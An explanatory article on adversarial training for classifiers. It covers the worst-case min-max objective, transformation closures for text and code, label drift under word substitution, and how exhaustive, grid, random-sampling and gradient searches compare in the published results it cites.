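# Strongest-adversary training: searching transformation closures and using random restarts to approximate the worst case

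## The worst-case input and why attacks can miss it

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model give the same answer when an input is changed in small or harmless-looking ways. For each example, it searches for an altered version on which the model does badly, then fits the model to that version instead of the original. In strongest-adversary training, the search should find the most damaging version that exists, or get as close to it as the computing budget allows.

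Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and assign a probability to each label on a fixed list. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how badly the classifier did. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so a probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise as each adjustable number increases. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise it.

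Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the inputs that such an attacker produces "adversarial examples". They could make every network they studied misclassify an image it had classified correctly, using a change that people could hardly see. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

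The worst-case input depends on the perturbation set, which is the collection of all altered versions of an input that the adversary may use. For small colour photographs, the common choice lets each colour value change by at most 8/255 of its range, which gives a continuous box around the original. For text or program code, the set consists of discrete alternatives. It is sometimes a transformation closure, which contains everything that can be reached by repeatedly applying some allowed transformations.

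### The min-max objective

Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $S(x)$ for the perturbation set. Adversarial training then aims at

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The expression's inner problem, or inner maximisation, is to find the altered input with the highest loss, with the model fixed. That loss is the original input's worst-case loss. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters so that the worst-case loss is small on average over the data.

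The form is much older than neural networks. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, Wald defined minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered an experimenter who must choose a decision rule without knowing which probability distribution produces the data. Each rule has some risk under each possible distribution, and the minimax rule has the smallest maximum risk. Wald thought this rule reasonable when the experimenter has no prior probabilities to average over.

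Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, applied the idea to planning problems with uncertain data. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) dates the first published study to 1973. The user specifies an "uncertainty set" of values that the unknown quantities might take and optimises for the worst values in it. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes this kind of uncertainty as deterministic and set-based, with no probabilities assigned to the values. A perturbation set is an uncertainty set around a single training example.

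The objective above takes a maximum for each example separately and then averages, whereas Wald's maximum ranges over whole distributions and gives a single worst risk. A model can therefore do well on this objective, and on the usual test score, while failing badly on a few inputs. That score, robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that a stated attack fails to make the model misclassify. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

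Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, brought the worst-case view to neural networks with a search that computes the gradient only once. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the full allowance $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, this shifts the model's score by $\epsilon m n$, so many changes too small to notice add up to a large one. In logistic regression, a linear classifier, the single step finds exactly the worst input within $\epsilon$ per pixel. On a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, so for them the step is only a guess at the worst input.

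In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the min-max objective central to the subject. They treat every attack as an algorithm, good or bad, for the inner maximization, and adversarial training as an attempt to solve the whole min-max problem. They replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps uphill on the loss and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it.

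### Why the error runs one way

Computing the inner maximum for a deep network is usually infeasible. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 adjustable numbers, and Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks of the loss inside the box around one image. An attack therefore evaluates some members of the set and returns the worst of them. Suppose a perturbation set has five members, there are two possible labels, and the attack has time to test three candidates.

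| Candidate | Size of change | Probability of correct label | Loss | Model's answer | Does the attack try it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | right | yes |
| B | 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | wrong | no |
| C | 3 | 0.70 | 0.36 | right | yes |
| D | 4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | right | yes |
| E | 5 | 0.10 | 2.30 | wrong | no |

The attack returns D, with a loss of 0.51, but the true worst-case loss is 2.30, at E. The model was right on all three candidates that the attack tried, so the tester counts this input as robust, even though the model is wrong on two other members of its perturbation set. A different choice of three might have found a higher loss, but none could have returned more than 2.30, because the maximum over part of a set cannot exceed the maximum over all of it. Any attack that stays inside the perturbation set therefore gives a lower bound on worst-case loss. Errors that the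 attack misses are not counted, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy for the same test inputs.

In ordinary testing, the average loss on a random sample may be too high or too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a loss measured against one particular attack is biased downwards, which only a better search can correct, however many images are tested. They re-tested PixelDefend, a 2017 defence that had 75% accuracy on small photographs under its original evaluation, and a different attack reduced its accuracy to below 10%.

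The gap can appear even when the defence isn't flawed. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same digit classifier in several ways, and its accuracy was 95.6% against a single gradient step and 89.3% against their most thorough version of PGD. The same happens with text. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) searched machine-written paraphrases of 185 financial sentences for ones that change a sentiment classifier's answer. The search succeeded on about 11% of the sentences with four paraphrases per sentence, about 31% with 25, and about 39% with every paraphrase they had kept (a median of 35). Even the last figure is a lower bound, because those paraphrases don't cover every way to reword a sentence.

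Lower bounds from different attacks combine well if they are combined input by input. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two test inputs and two attacks, each of which fools the model on a different input. The error rate is 50% under each attack alone, so taking the higher of the two rates still gives 50%. Taking the more successful attack for each input gives the true rate, 100%.

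An upper bound on worst-case loss has to come from another kind of calculation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, separates an attack, which is a search, from a certificate, which is a proof that no member of the perturbation set changes the prediction. Suppose that the correct label leads its nearest rival by 3 points of score, and that one can prove the lead shrinks by at most 0.4 points per unit of change. Within a radius of 5 it can lose at most 2 points, so the answer is safe. If the best provable rate is 0.8, the possible loss is 4 points and the calculation settles nothing, even if the input is in fact perfectly safe. Certificates err on the pessimistic side, and so

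$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

When the perturbation set is finite and small enough to check in full, the true figure is available directly and neither bound is necessary.

### Three meanings of "strongest"

The min-max objective defines the strongest adversarial example as the one with the highest loss inside a fixed perturbation set. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this measure alongside another common one, the smallest change that produces an error, which Szegedy and colleagues also sought in 2013. An adversary may simply want a misclassification, in which case any input that causes one works equally well.

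These can pick out different inputs. Take a picture of a cat, a classifier with three labels, and three candidates that all lie within the allowed set:

| Candidate | Size of change | Cat | Dog | Fox | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.73 | dog (wrong) |
| Q | 5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | dog (wrong) |
| R | 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | cat (right) |

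The smallest change that causes an error is P. An attack that starts with the largest changes and stops at the first error it finds returns Q. R has the highest loss but does not fool the classifier, because the remaining probability is split between two wrong labels. So a search that perfectly maximises cross-entropy could still report this input as robust. Uesato and colleagues avoid this by minimising the correct label's score minus the highest score among the wrong labels, which is negative exactly when the model errs.

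Smallest-change results are upper bounds on the true smallest change. A search that misses P and finds Q reports a distance of 5 when the true distance is 2, which also makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Searching to train and searching to test

The same attack can be used in testing, where a miss inflates the reported robustness, and in training, where the attack's output is used to compute the next parameter update. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, shows that in the ideal case of a smooth loss, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions don't hold for real networks, because the networks' losses have kinks and the attack finds only approximate maxima. The training loss in their experiments still fell steadily, which suggests that a model can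 learn from an imperfect search.

Training against a weak attack can also leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on small photographs using only the single gradient step, it reached 95.1% accuracy against that step, better than its 90.3% on unaltered photographs, but 0.0% against PGD. Testing the network only with the attack used to train it would have missed this failure. They attribute it to the one-step attack producing a very restricted range of examples, which the network can overfit.

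A trainer must also choose when to run the search. Offline generation runs the attack once against an existing model and adds the results to the training data. Online generation repeats the attack as the parameters change. The min-max objective calls for online generation because the maximum inside it depends on the current $\theta$. In the five-candidate example, training on a saved copy of E may bring its loss down to 0.2, while B stays at 0.80 and becomes the worst input. Early work on images was already online in this sense. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of it, and Goodfellow and colleagues made new ones against the current version of the model.

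Offline generation was the norm for some years in language processing, where each attack may need a slow search over word substitutions. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) compared the two methods across a range of tasks and found that online generation produced markedly more robust models but took much more computation. It also found that random synonym substitutions worked about as well as the usual offline attack in a fraction of the training time, which suggests that much of the one-off search was wasted effort. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) also reported that online examples gave higher robustness, against all four attacks it tried on a set of news articles.

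*SemRoDe* (2024) is the exception. It generates word-level adversarial examples once, during the first pass over the data. It also tested regenerating them at every pass, and concluded that a single round was sufficient and faster. But the method trains the model to give original and altered texts similar internal representations, which may require only a fair sample of altered texts, not the worst one for the current model.

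## Sets of inputs reachable by allowed transformations

Both one-off and repeated searches need a perturbation set to search. A pixel's brightness can change very slightly, but a word can't change partway from "film" to "movie", so researchers usually define the set for text and program code by listing the edits they allow.

### From single edits to a closure

A transformation is a rule that turns one input into another, such as deleting a word. Many rules involve a further choice, for instance which new name to give a variable in a program. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, treat this choice as a parameter $r$, so that $t(r, x)$ is what transformation $t$ makes of input $x$. Composition means applying one transformation to the output of another. A sequence of $k$ transformations produces

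$$t_k(r_k, \ldots\, t_2(r_2, t_1(r_1, x)) \ldots).$$

To build the transformation closure of $x$, start with $x$ alone, apply every allowed transformation in every possible way, add the results to the collection, and repeat. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the list of allowed transformations, then

$$C_0(x) = \{x\}, \qquad C_k(x) = C_{k-1}(x) \,\cup\, \{\, t(r, z) : t \in \mathcal{T},\; z \in C_{k-1}(x) \,\},$$

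with $r$ ranging over all permitted parameters. $C_k(x)$ contains everything within $k$ steps of $x$, and the full closure is the union of these sets over all $k$. It is often infinite, because a rule that duplicates a word or inserts a print statement can be used again and again. In practice, researchers fix a maximum $k$, the depth.

A single limit treats all the edits alike. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, give each transformation its own limit and write the specification as

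$$S = \{(T_1, d_1), \ldots, (T_n, d_n)\},$$

where the adversary may apply $T_i$ up to $d_i$ times. Each $T_i$ has a pattern that picks out the pieces of text it can change, and a function that lists the replacements for a piece.

One of their examples starts from "This house is nice". $T_{nice}$ replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", and $T_{swap}$ exchanges two adjacent vowels. Under $\{(T_{nice}, 1), (T_{swap}, 1)\}$ the sentence has six members, including itself:

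| No vowel swap | Vowel swap |
|---|---|
| This house is nice | This huose is nice |
| This house is enjoyable | This huose is enjoyable |
| This house is pleasant | This huose is pleasant |

The set does not include "This house is plaesant", although reaching it takes only one use of each rule. Zhang and colleagues match their patterns against the original string and don't let the matched pieces overlap, so no character can change twice. If the rules instead ran one after the other, the adversary could write "pleasant" and then swap its vowels, and the set would have seven members. With no limits, it would also contain "This huose is plaesant", its eighth and last member. The specification therefore describes a subset of the full closure, and methods from two papers that allow nominally the same edits may search different sets.

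### When order matters

The result of combining two harmless edits, such as changes to brightness and contrast, can depend on their order. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) puts pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Its brightness change adds a number to every pixel, its contrast change multiplies every pixel by a number, and both clip the results to this range. With a brightness change of +0.2 and a contrast factor of 0.5, a pixel of 0.4 ends at 0.3 if the brightness changes first (0.4 to 0.6 to 0.3) and at 0.4 if the contrast changes first (0.4 to 0.2 to 0.4).

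An adversary with $n$ such edits can apply them in $n!$ orders, or 120 for five edits. Hsiung and colleagues use gradient steps to learn both the order of the edits and the strength of each one. Learning the order raised the attack's success rate over a random order by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 7 points on ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

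Edits to separate parts of an input usually commute, meaning their order makes no difference. Suppose the adversary may delete up to two common words from "They are at school". There are five sequences of deletions: none, "are" alone, "at" alone, "are" then "at", and "at" then "are". The last two both give "They school", so the set has four members. Five word swaps at five different positions can be made in 120 orders, all of which produce the same sentence. Counting sequences can therefore greatly overstate the number of distinct inputs, and a search that doesn't recognise duplicates wastes part of its budget retesting inputs.

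### Norm balls, unions and orbits

The box around a photograph is a norm ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance of the original. A closure instead contains every input reachable through allowed edits. Rotating a photograph by 90 degrees changes nearly every pixel, so the result lies far outside any small norm ball, but it is one step away if rotation is an allowed edit. Robustness to one kind of set does not guarantee robustness to the other. Hsiung and colleagues found that models trained against changes within such a box became fragile when the attack altered hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation.

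A union of perturbation types lets the adversary choose one type of edit for each attack, but not mix types. Its worst-case loss is the highest of the worst-case losses for the separate types, so a tester can attack each type in turn. Separate attacks are not enough for composition, which lets the adversary mix types. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the string "cc" and two rules, one that moves a letter back one place in the alphabet and one that moves a letter forward, each used at most once. The union contains "cc", "bc", "cb", "dc" and "cd". Composition adds "bd" and "db", and a model that is right on all five strings in the union may still fail on these.

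When the transformations form a group, an input's closure is called its orbit. A group includes a transformation that does nothing, an inverse that undoes each transformation, and a single transformation equivalent to applying any two in a row. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) gives the example of rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, under which an image's orbit consists of its four rotated versions. All members of an orbit share that orbit, so the worst case is the same whichever member one starts from, and the input space divides into orbits that don't overlap.

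Cropping isn't a group operation, because nothing restores the lost edge of the picture. Deleting words isn't one either, since deletions can turn "They are at school" into "They school" but can't turn it back. A set of transformations can also satisfy only part of the definition of a group. *TPC* (2022), which deals with models of three-dimensional point clouds, uses the term "composable" for a set that is closed under composition, such as rotations. Five rotations about one axis amount to a single rotation, so a deeper search reaches no new inputs. It can reach new ones if each step is limited. For example, if each rotation can be at most 10 degrees, five of them can reach 50 degrees.

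### How large the sets are

Ramakrishnan and colleagues allowed eight transformations of program code, which form $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences of length five, not counting the choice of the transformations' parameters. If $V$ names are available, there are roughly $V^n$ ways to rename a function's $n$ arguments, and $V$ is easily in the thousands.

For edits that each replace a different piece of text, the count is simple. If $m$ pieces have $c$ alternatives each and the adversary may change up to $d$ pieces, the set has

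$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{m}{i} c^i$$

members. Ten replaceable words with three synonyms each give 436 variants when at most two words may change. Without a limit they give $4^{10}$, which is over a million.

Published sets range from a few dozen inputs to far more than any computer could check. The character and word edits in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The estimates for synonym replacement come from *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, by Maor Ivgi and Jonathan Berant. They used single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), Wikipedia passages with yes/no questions (BoolQ) and full-length film reviews (IMDB).

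| Input | Allowed edits | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 56 words or other tokens | delete up to 4 common words, replace up to 2 words with synonyms | at most 68,002 |
| First 30 characters of a 300-character text | delete up to 4 characters, replace up to 2 with a neighbouring key | 7,499,469 |
| All 300 characters of a text | delete up to 4 characters, replace up to 1 with a neighbouring key | 20,252,321,116 |
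| Average SST-2 sentence, 8.9 words | synonym replacement | about 28 |
| Average BoolQ passage, 97.7 words | synonym replacement | about $4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Average IMDB review, 242.4 words | synonym replacement | about $2 \times 10^{64}$ |

At a thousand model evaluations per second, evaluating every member of a single input's set takes just over a minute for the set with 68,002 members and about 234 days for the one with 20 billion.

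The synonym estimates seem to assume that any number of words may change. An average IMDB review has 97.3 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, which gives $4.6^{97.3}$, or about $3 \times 10^{64}$, variants. But Ivgi and Berant let their attacks change only a tenth of the words. With that cap, the same averages give around $10^{37}$ variants for an IMDB review and only seven or eight for an SST-2 sentence. The cap therefore makes it trivial to check every variant of a short sentence, but long reviews still have far too many to check.

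The number of reachable inputs also depends on the substitution dictionary. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight similar words for each original word, subject to further checks. They counted a median of $10^{31}$ variants per IMDB review and a maximum of $10^{271}$.

### Does every member keep its label?

Adversarial training gives every member of the perturbation set the original input's label. There is a good argument for this with program code. If each edit preserves the program's behaviour exactly, so does any sequence of edits, however long. But when each edit only keeps the input similar to the previous version, many edits together can change the correct label. For example, rotating a handwritten 6 by 10 degrees leaves it a 6, but eighteen such rotations make it a 9.

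Repeated word substitutions can make a sentence's meaning drift in the same way. Jia and colleagues noted that an earlier attack could replace the same word several times, each time with a neighbour of the latest replacement, moving further from the original meaning. When they treated all words connected by such chains as equivalent, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into a single class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Under unlimited substitution, "a good film" and "a bad film" would have the same closure but opposite labels, so no classifier could label every member of that closure correctly for both sentences. Jia and colleagues therefore defined the allowed words relative to the original sentence and banned repeated substitution.

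That stops the drift but doesn't remove the bad dictionary entries. TextFooler, a widely used attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaces words with others that have similar word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words). Ivgi and Berant found that its rules allowed "compelling" to become "unconvincing" in a favourable sentence about a film, a single swap that reversed the sentence's correct label.

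A transformation that preserves meaning can still change the correct answer. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but may change its correct label if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

Estimates of how often the swaps fail to preserve meaning depend heavily on what researchers ask people. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, judges scored each altered text as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The averages were 0.91 on film-review sentences and 0.86 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Morris and colleagues objected that two texts can look similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes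 preserved the meaning. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and those of another attack 2.70, both below 4, the score for "agree".

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were more critical in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They asked people to rate individual word swaps from four attacks on BERT, a language model from 2018. Even for TextFooler, which did best, only 24% of swaps shown in context scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving meaning. If each swap is valid with probability $p$, and swaps are independent, all $i$ swaps in an example are valid with probability $p^i$. At 24%, that is about 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues averaged over the number of swaps each attack made and estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

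The share of examples whose correct label changed must be lower than this figure, perhaps much lower, because the figure counts an example as invalid if any one of its swaps alters the meaning. A glowing review with one badly chosen word is still positive. Even so, small error rates compound across swaps, which matters when designing a large set. If 95% of swaps were valid, only 28% of texts with 25 independent swaps would have no invalid ones.

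### Filtering the set

Ivgi and Berant tried to remove bad word swaps before any search began. A replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word. It could not raise the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, by more than 25% under the 2019 model GPT-2. The 15 words around the swap also had to score at least 0.7 for similarity to the original, using a separate model that compares the meanings of passages. For the yes/no questions, they also left unchanged any noun, verb or adjective in the passage that appeared in the question.

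These filters check each swap separately, but the adversary can combine any swaps that pass. To test the combinations, Ivgi and Berant asked 25 graduate students in language processing to classify examples. The test used 100 examples from SST-2, 100 from BoolQ and 50 from IMDB, each in three versions: the original, a random member of the set, and a member found by best-first search, which always extends the most promising partial change so far. Two students labelled each version, and no student saw more than one version of the same example.

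| Dataset | Human accuracy on originals | On random members | On members found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

People did about as well on random members of the set as on the originals, which is decent evidence that most members keep their labels. The drop for members found by search is small but appears in all three datasets. It is about 2 percentage points on IMDB and 5.5 on BoolQ.

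Attacks succeed much less often under strict filters. When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Ivgi and Berant found that under TextFooler's looser rules, with no limit on the number of swaps or the search budget, attacks on ordinarily trained models succeeded almost every time. Under Ivgi and Berant's own rules, these models kept a robust accuracy of 80.5% on SST-2 and 41.2% on IMDB.

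A stricter filter isn't necessarily more accurate, though. Hauser and colleagues observed that the thresholds proposed by Morris and colleagues would also exclude many swaps that people had judged valid. Excluding valid swaps leaves out real failures. An attack can overstate but not understate robust accuracy on the set as defined. But if a loose filter lets in invalid inputs, correct answers get counted as failures, and the model can look less robust than it is on the intended set.

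### Why the worst case is so often invalid

The inner maximisation measures loss against the original label, even when a transformation has changed the correct one. Suppose a search starts from a favourable review and has two candidates left. The first is still favourable but awkwardly worded, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.45, for a loss of 0.80. In the second, a swap has made the review unfavourable, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. The search returns the second candidate, although the model classified it correctly. A better model would give "positive" an even lower probability for that review, which would raise the loss further.

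Keeping label-changing members rare offers little protection against a strong search. If one member in a thousand has changed its label, a single random draw will pick such a member 0.1% of the time, but a perfect search will return one whenever it has the highest loss in the set. Excluding these members therefore matters more as the search improves.

Human judgements provide evidence of this selection. *Double Perturbation* (2021) searched for sentences close to the originals on which a synonym swap would change a classifier's answer. Annotators judged that the swap preserved the sentiment in 85% of the original sentences, but in only 71% of those the search found. Hauser and colleagues found that all four attacks they studied tended to choose replacements with low similarity to the original word, near the limit of what the rules allowed.

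Recent word-swap attacks still change the meaning of some sentences. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to check whether five of these attacks worked by changing the original meaning. On film-review sentences, all five scored between 61% and 66% for preserved meaning, though GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered sentences correctly. Some of that gap may come from GPT-4o's own mistakes, since it can also be fooled.

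An invalid member of the set spoils one measurement in testing, but in training it becomes a wrongly labelled example that pushes the model towards classifying "unconvincing" as praise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on TextFooler's output, examples made under the original loose rules lowered the models' accuracy, while those made under the stricter rules did not. Ivgi and Berant trained with search inside their filtered set. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed about level on SST-2 (91.9% before, 91.7% after) and rose from 93.4% to 94.2% on IMDB and from 84.5% to 86.5% on BoolQ.

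Shao and colleagues prove that training on transformed data can reduce accuracy even if every transformation preserves the label. For example, a model may be able to classify correctly all the upright cars it will encounter, but not upright and upside-down cars together. If training gives both the same weight, the model may get some upright cars wrong to fit upside-down ones that never occur in use.

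## Checking every candidate, or the worst of a random sample

The simplest search, exhaustive enumeration, runs the model on every member of the perturbation set and keeps the one with the highest loss. It needs no gradients and finds the exact inner maximum. The share of test inputs that the model gets right at every member, called exhaustive accuracy, is therefore the true robust accuracy for that set.

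Checking every member of the closure takes one forward pass per member to compute the model's answer. A tester can stop at the first error, but must check every member before counting an input as robust. A trainer can't stop early, because the worst member may come last, and must repeat the full check each time the example comes up in training.

Some sets of candidates are small enough to check in full. Language models can change their answers when the worked examples in a prompt are reordered, but four examples have only 24 orders. *PEARL* (2025) trains models for the worst order and reports that this often improved worst-case performance by more than 10% with three or more examples. *perturber* (2026) defines 68 meaning-preserving changes to text for testing language models and applies them one at a time. If each change has a single outcome, trying them all takes 68 passes per input. Trying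 every ordered pair of different changes would take another 4,556.

### Grids cover only their own points

A rotation angle has infinitely many possible values, so nobody can try them all. Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced values for each parameter. If there are $d$ parameters and parameter $i$ gets $n_i$ values, the search takes $n_1 \times n_2 \times \cdots \times n_d$ forward passes.

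In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an adversary rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. That takes three parameters: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. They tried 31 angles and five values for each shift, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$ combinations. The same approach is infeasible for the pixel box around a small colour photograph, because even two values for each of its 3,072 numbers would make about $10^{925}$ combinations.

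A grid search checks only the points on the grid, so it can miss failures between them and overstate accuracy over the full range. In this grid, neighbouring points are 2 degrees or 1.5 pixels apart for the small CIFAR-10 photographs. For the larger ImageNet photographs, the shifts are 12 pixels apart.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested ImageNet classifiers on every whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction, 169 in all, with pixels that left one edge re-entering at the opposite one. One classifier's design guarantees the same answer under any such shift, and its accuracy was 68.4% both on the unaltered images and at the worst of the 169 shifts. Its accuracy fell to 62.9% on a second grid of 169 shifts, which were spaced half a pixel apart and reached only three pixels in each direction.

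The second grid's 169 points amount to only four distinct tests of this classifier, because the classifier must give the same answer for any two half-pixel shifts that differ by a whole number of pixels. *Alias-Free ViT* predicts a further drop under arbitrary fractional shifts.

### What k random draws can find

Worst-of-$k$ draws $k$ random members of the perturbation set, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the highest loss. It requires $k$ forward passes, however many parameters define the perturbation set. It can also sample perturbations that lie between grid points.

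If a share $p$ of the set fools the model, the chance that $k$ independent draws include at least one such member is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With ten random draws, the chance of finding at least one candidate that fools the model is 89% if a fifth of the set does, but under 10% if only one in a hundred does. Reaching 95% in the second case would take 299 draws.

On average, a share $1/(k+1)$ of the set has a higher loss than the worst of $k$ random draws, which is about 9% for ten draws and 1% for a hundred. Worst-of-$k$ therefore estimates a high percentile of the loss. How close this is to the maximum depends on how sharply the loss rises within the few per cent of the set with the highest loss.

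### Rotations and shifts: three attacks compared

Engstrom and colleagues compared their grid with worst-of-10 and with a gradient attack. The gradient attack starts from a random rotation and shift, then takes 200 PGD steps that adjust the three rotation and shift parameters instead of the pixels. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the attack takes about 400 passes. They tested classifiers with standard training and classifiers trained with random augmentation, which applies one random rotation and shift to each training image.

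| Model | Unaltered images | Gradient attack (about 400 passes) | Worst-of-10 (10 passes) | Grid (775 passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 66.1% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

The worst of ten random transformations lowered accuracy far more than 200 gradient steps did, with a fortieth of the passes. On photographs, the gradient attack was about as effective as a single random rotation and shift. The standard CIFAR-10 model kept 60.9% accuracy under one random transformation and 62.7% under the gradient attack, while the standard ImageNet model kept 63.4% and 63.1%. Gradients did help on handwritten digits, where they reduced a standard model's accuracy to 79.8%, compared with 94.2% for one random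 transformation. Even there, worst-of-10 reduced it further, to 73.3%, and the grid search to 26.0%.

In the same table, worst-of-10 caused 81% of the grid's drop in accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 model, but only 32% on the augmented model. Augmentation seems to remove the wide regions of failure first and leave narrow ones, which a few random draws usually miss. An attack that looks nearly exhaustive on a fragile model can therefore be much weaker on a more robust one.

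Testing rotations and shifts separately takes fewer passes (31 plus 25) than testing every combination, but it underestimates how far accuracy can fall. The standard CIFAR-10 model kept 24.7% accuracy under the worst rotation on the grid and 66.2% under the worst shift, but only 2.8% when the adversary could combine them.

The model still fails when the whole image stays in view. Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to prevent cropping and retrained, but accuracy under the grid was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. How the empty corners are filled does affect accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model trained with random augmentation and black corners had 59.9% accuracy on a grid of images with black corners, but 40.6% when mirrored pieces of the image filled them. The filling rule is therefore part of the perturbation set, even though people don't usually think of it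 as something the adversary chooses.

### Why gradients fail with only three parameters

Gradients work in a space of 3,072 pixel values but fail in the space of three numbers that describe a rotation and a shift. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift for a few images and found many separate peaks, most of them low. Suppose the loss has a peak of 0.4 at a rotation of 6 degrees and another of 2.5 at −22 degrees, with a valley between them. A gradient attack that starts at 4 degrees climbs to the nearby peak and stays there, because moving towards the higher one would first lower the loss. A grid search with points 2 degrees apart tries both peaks and so finds the higher one.

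The pixel box also has many peaks, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the peaks that PGD found had similar losses, so it mattered little which one the attack reached. For rotations and shifts, it does matter. On handwritten digits, their loss surface had fewer peaks, but it had large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction.

The problem has persisted since the 2017 classifiers. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system that estimates an aircraft's position from photographs of a runway, and counted an error above 1,000 metres as a failure. A modern version of PGD did no better than random sampling when the camera's roll angle was the only parameter, and did worse when they added contrast as a second.

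A third method, GeoRobust, found the most failures. It divides the range of parameters into boxes, tests the centre of each, and splits the boxes that could still contain the largest error under some assumption about how fast the error can change. A large box remains a candidate because one test gives little information about the rest of it. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate changes of contrast, GeoRobust raised the median error above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image, while the gradient attack levelled off at around 500 metres.

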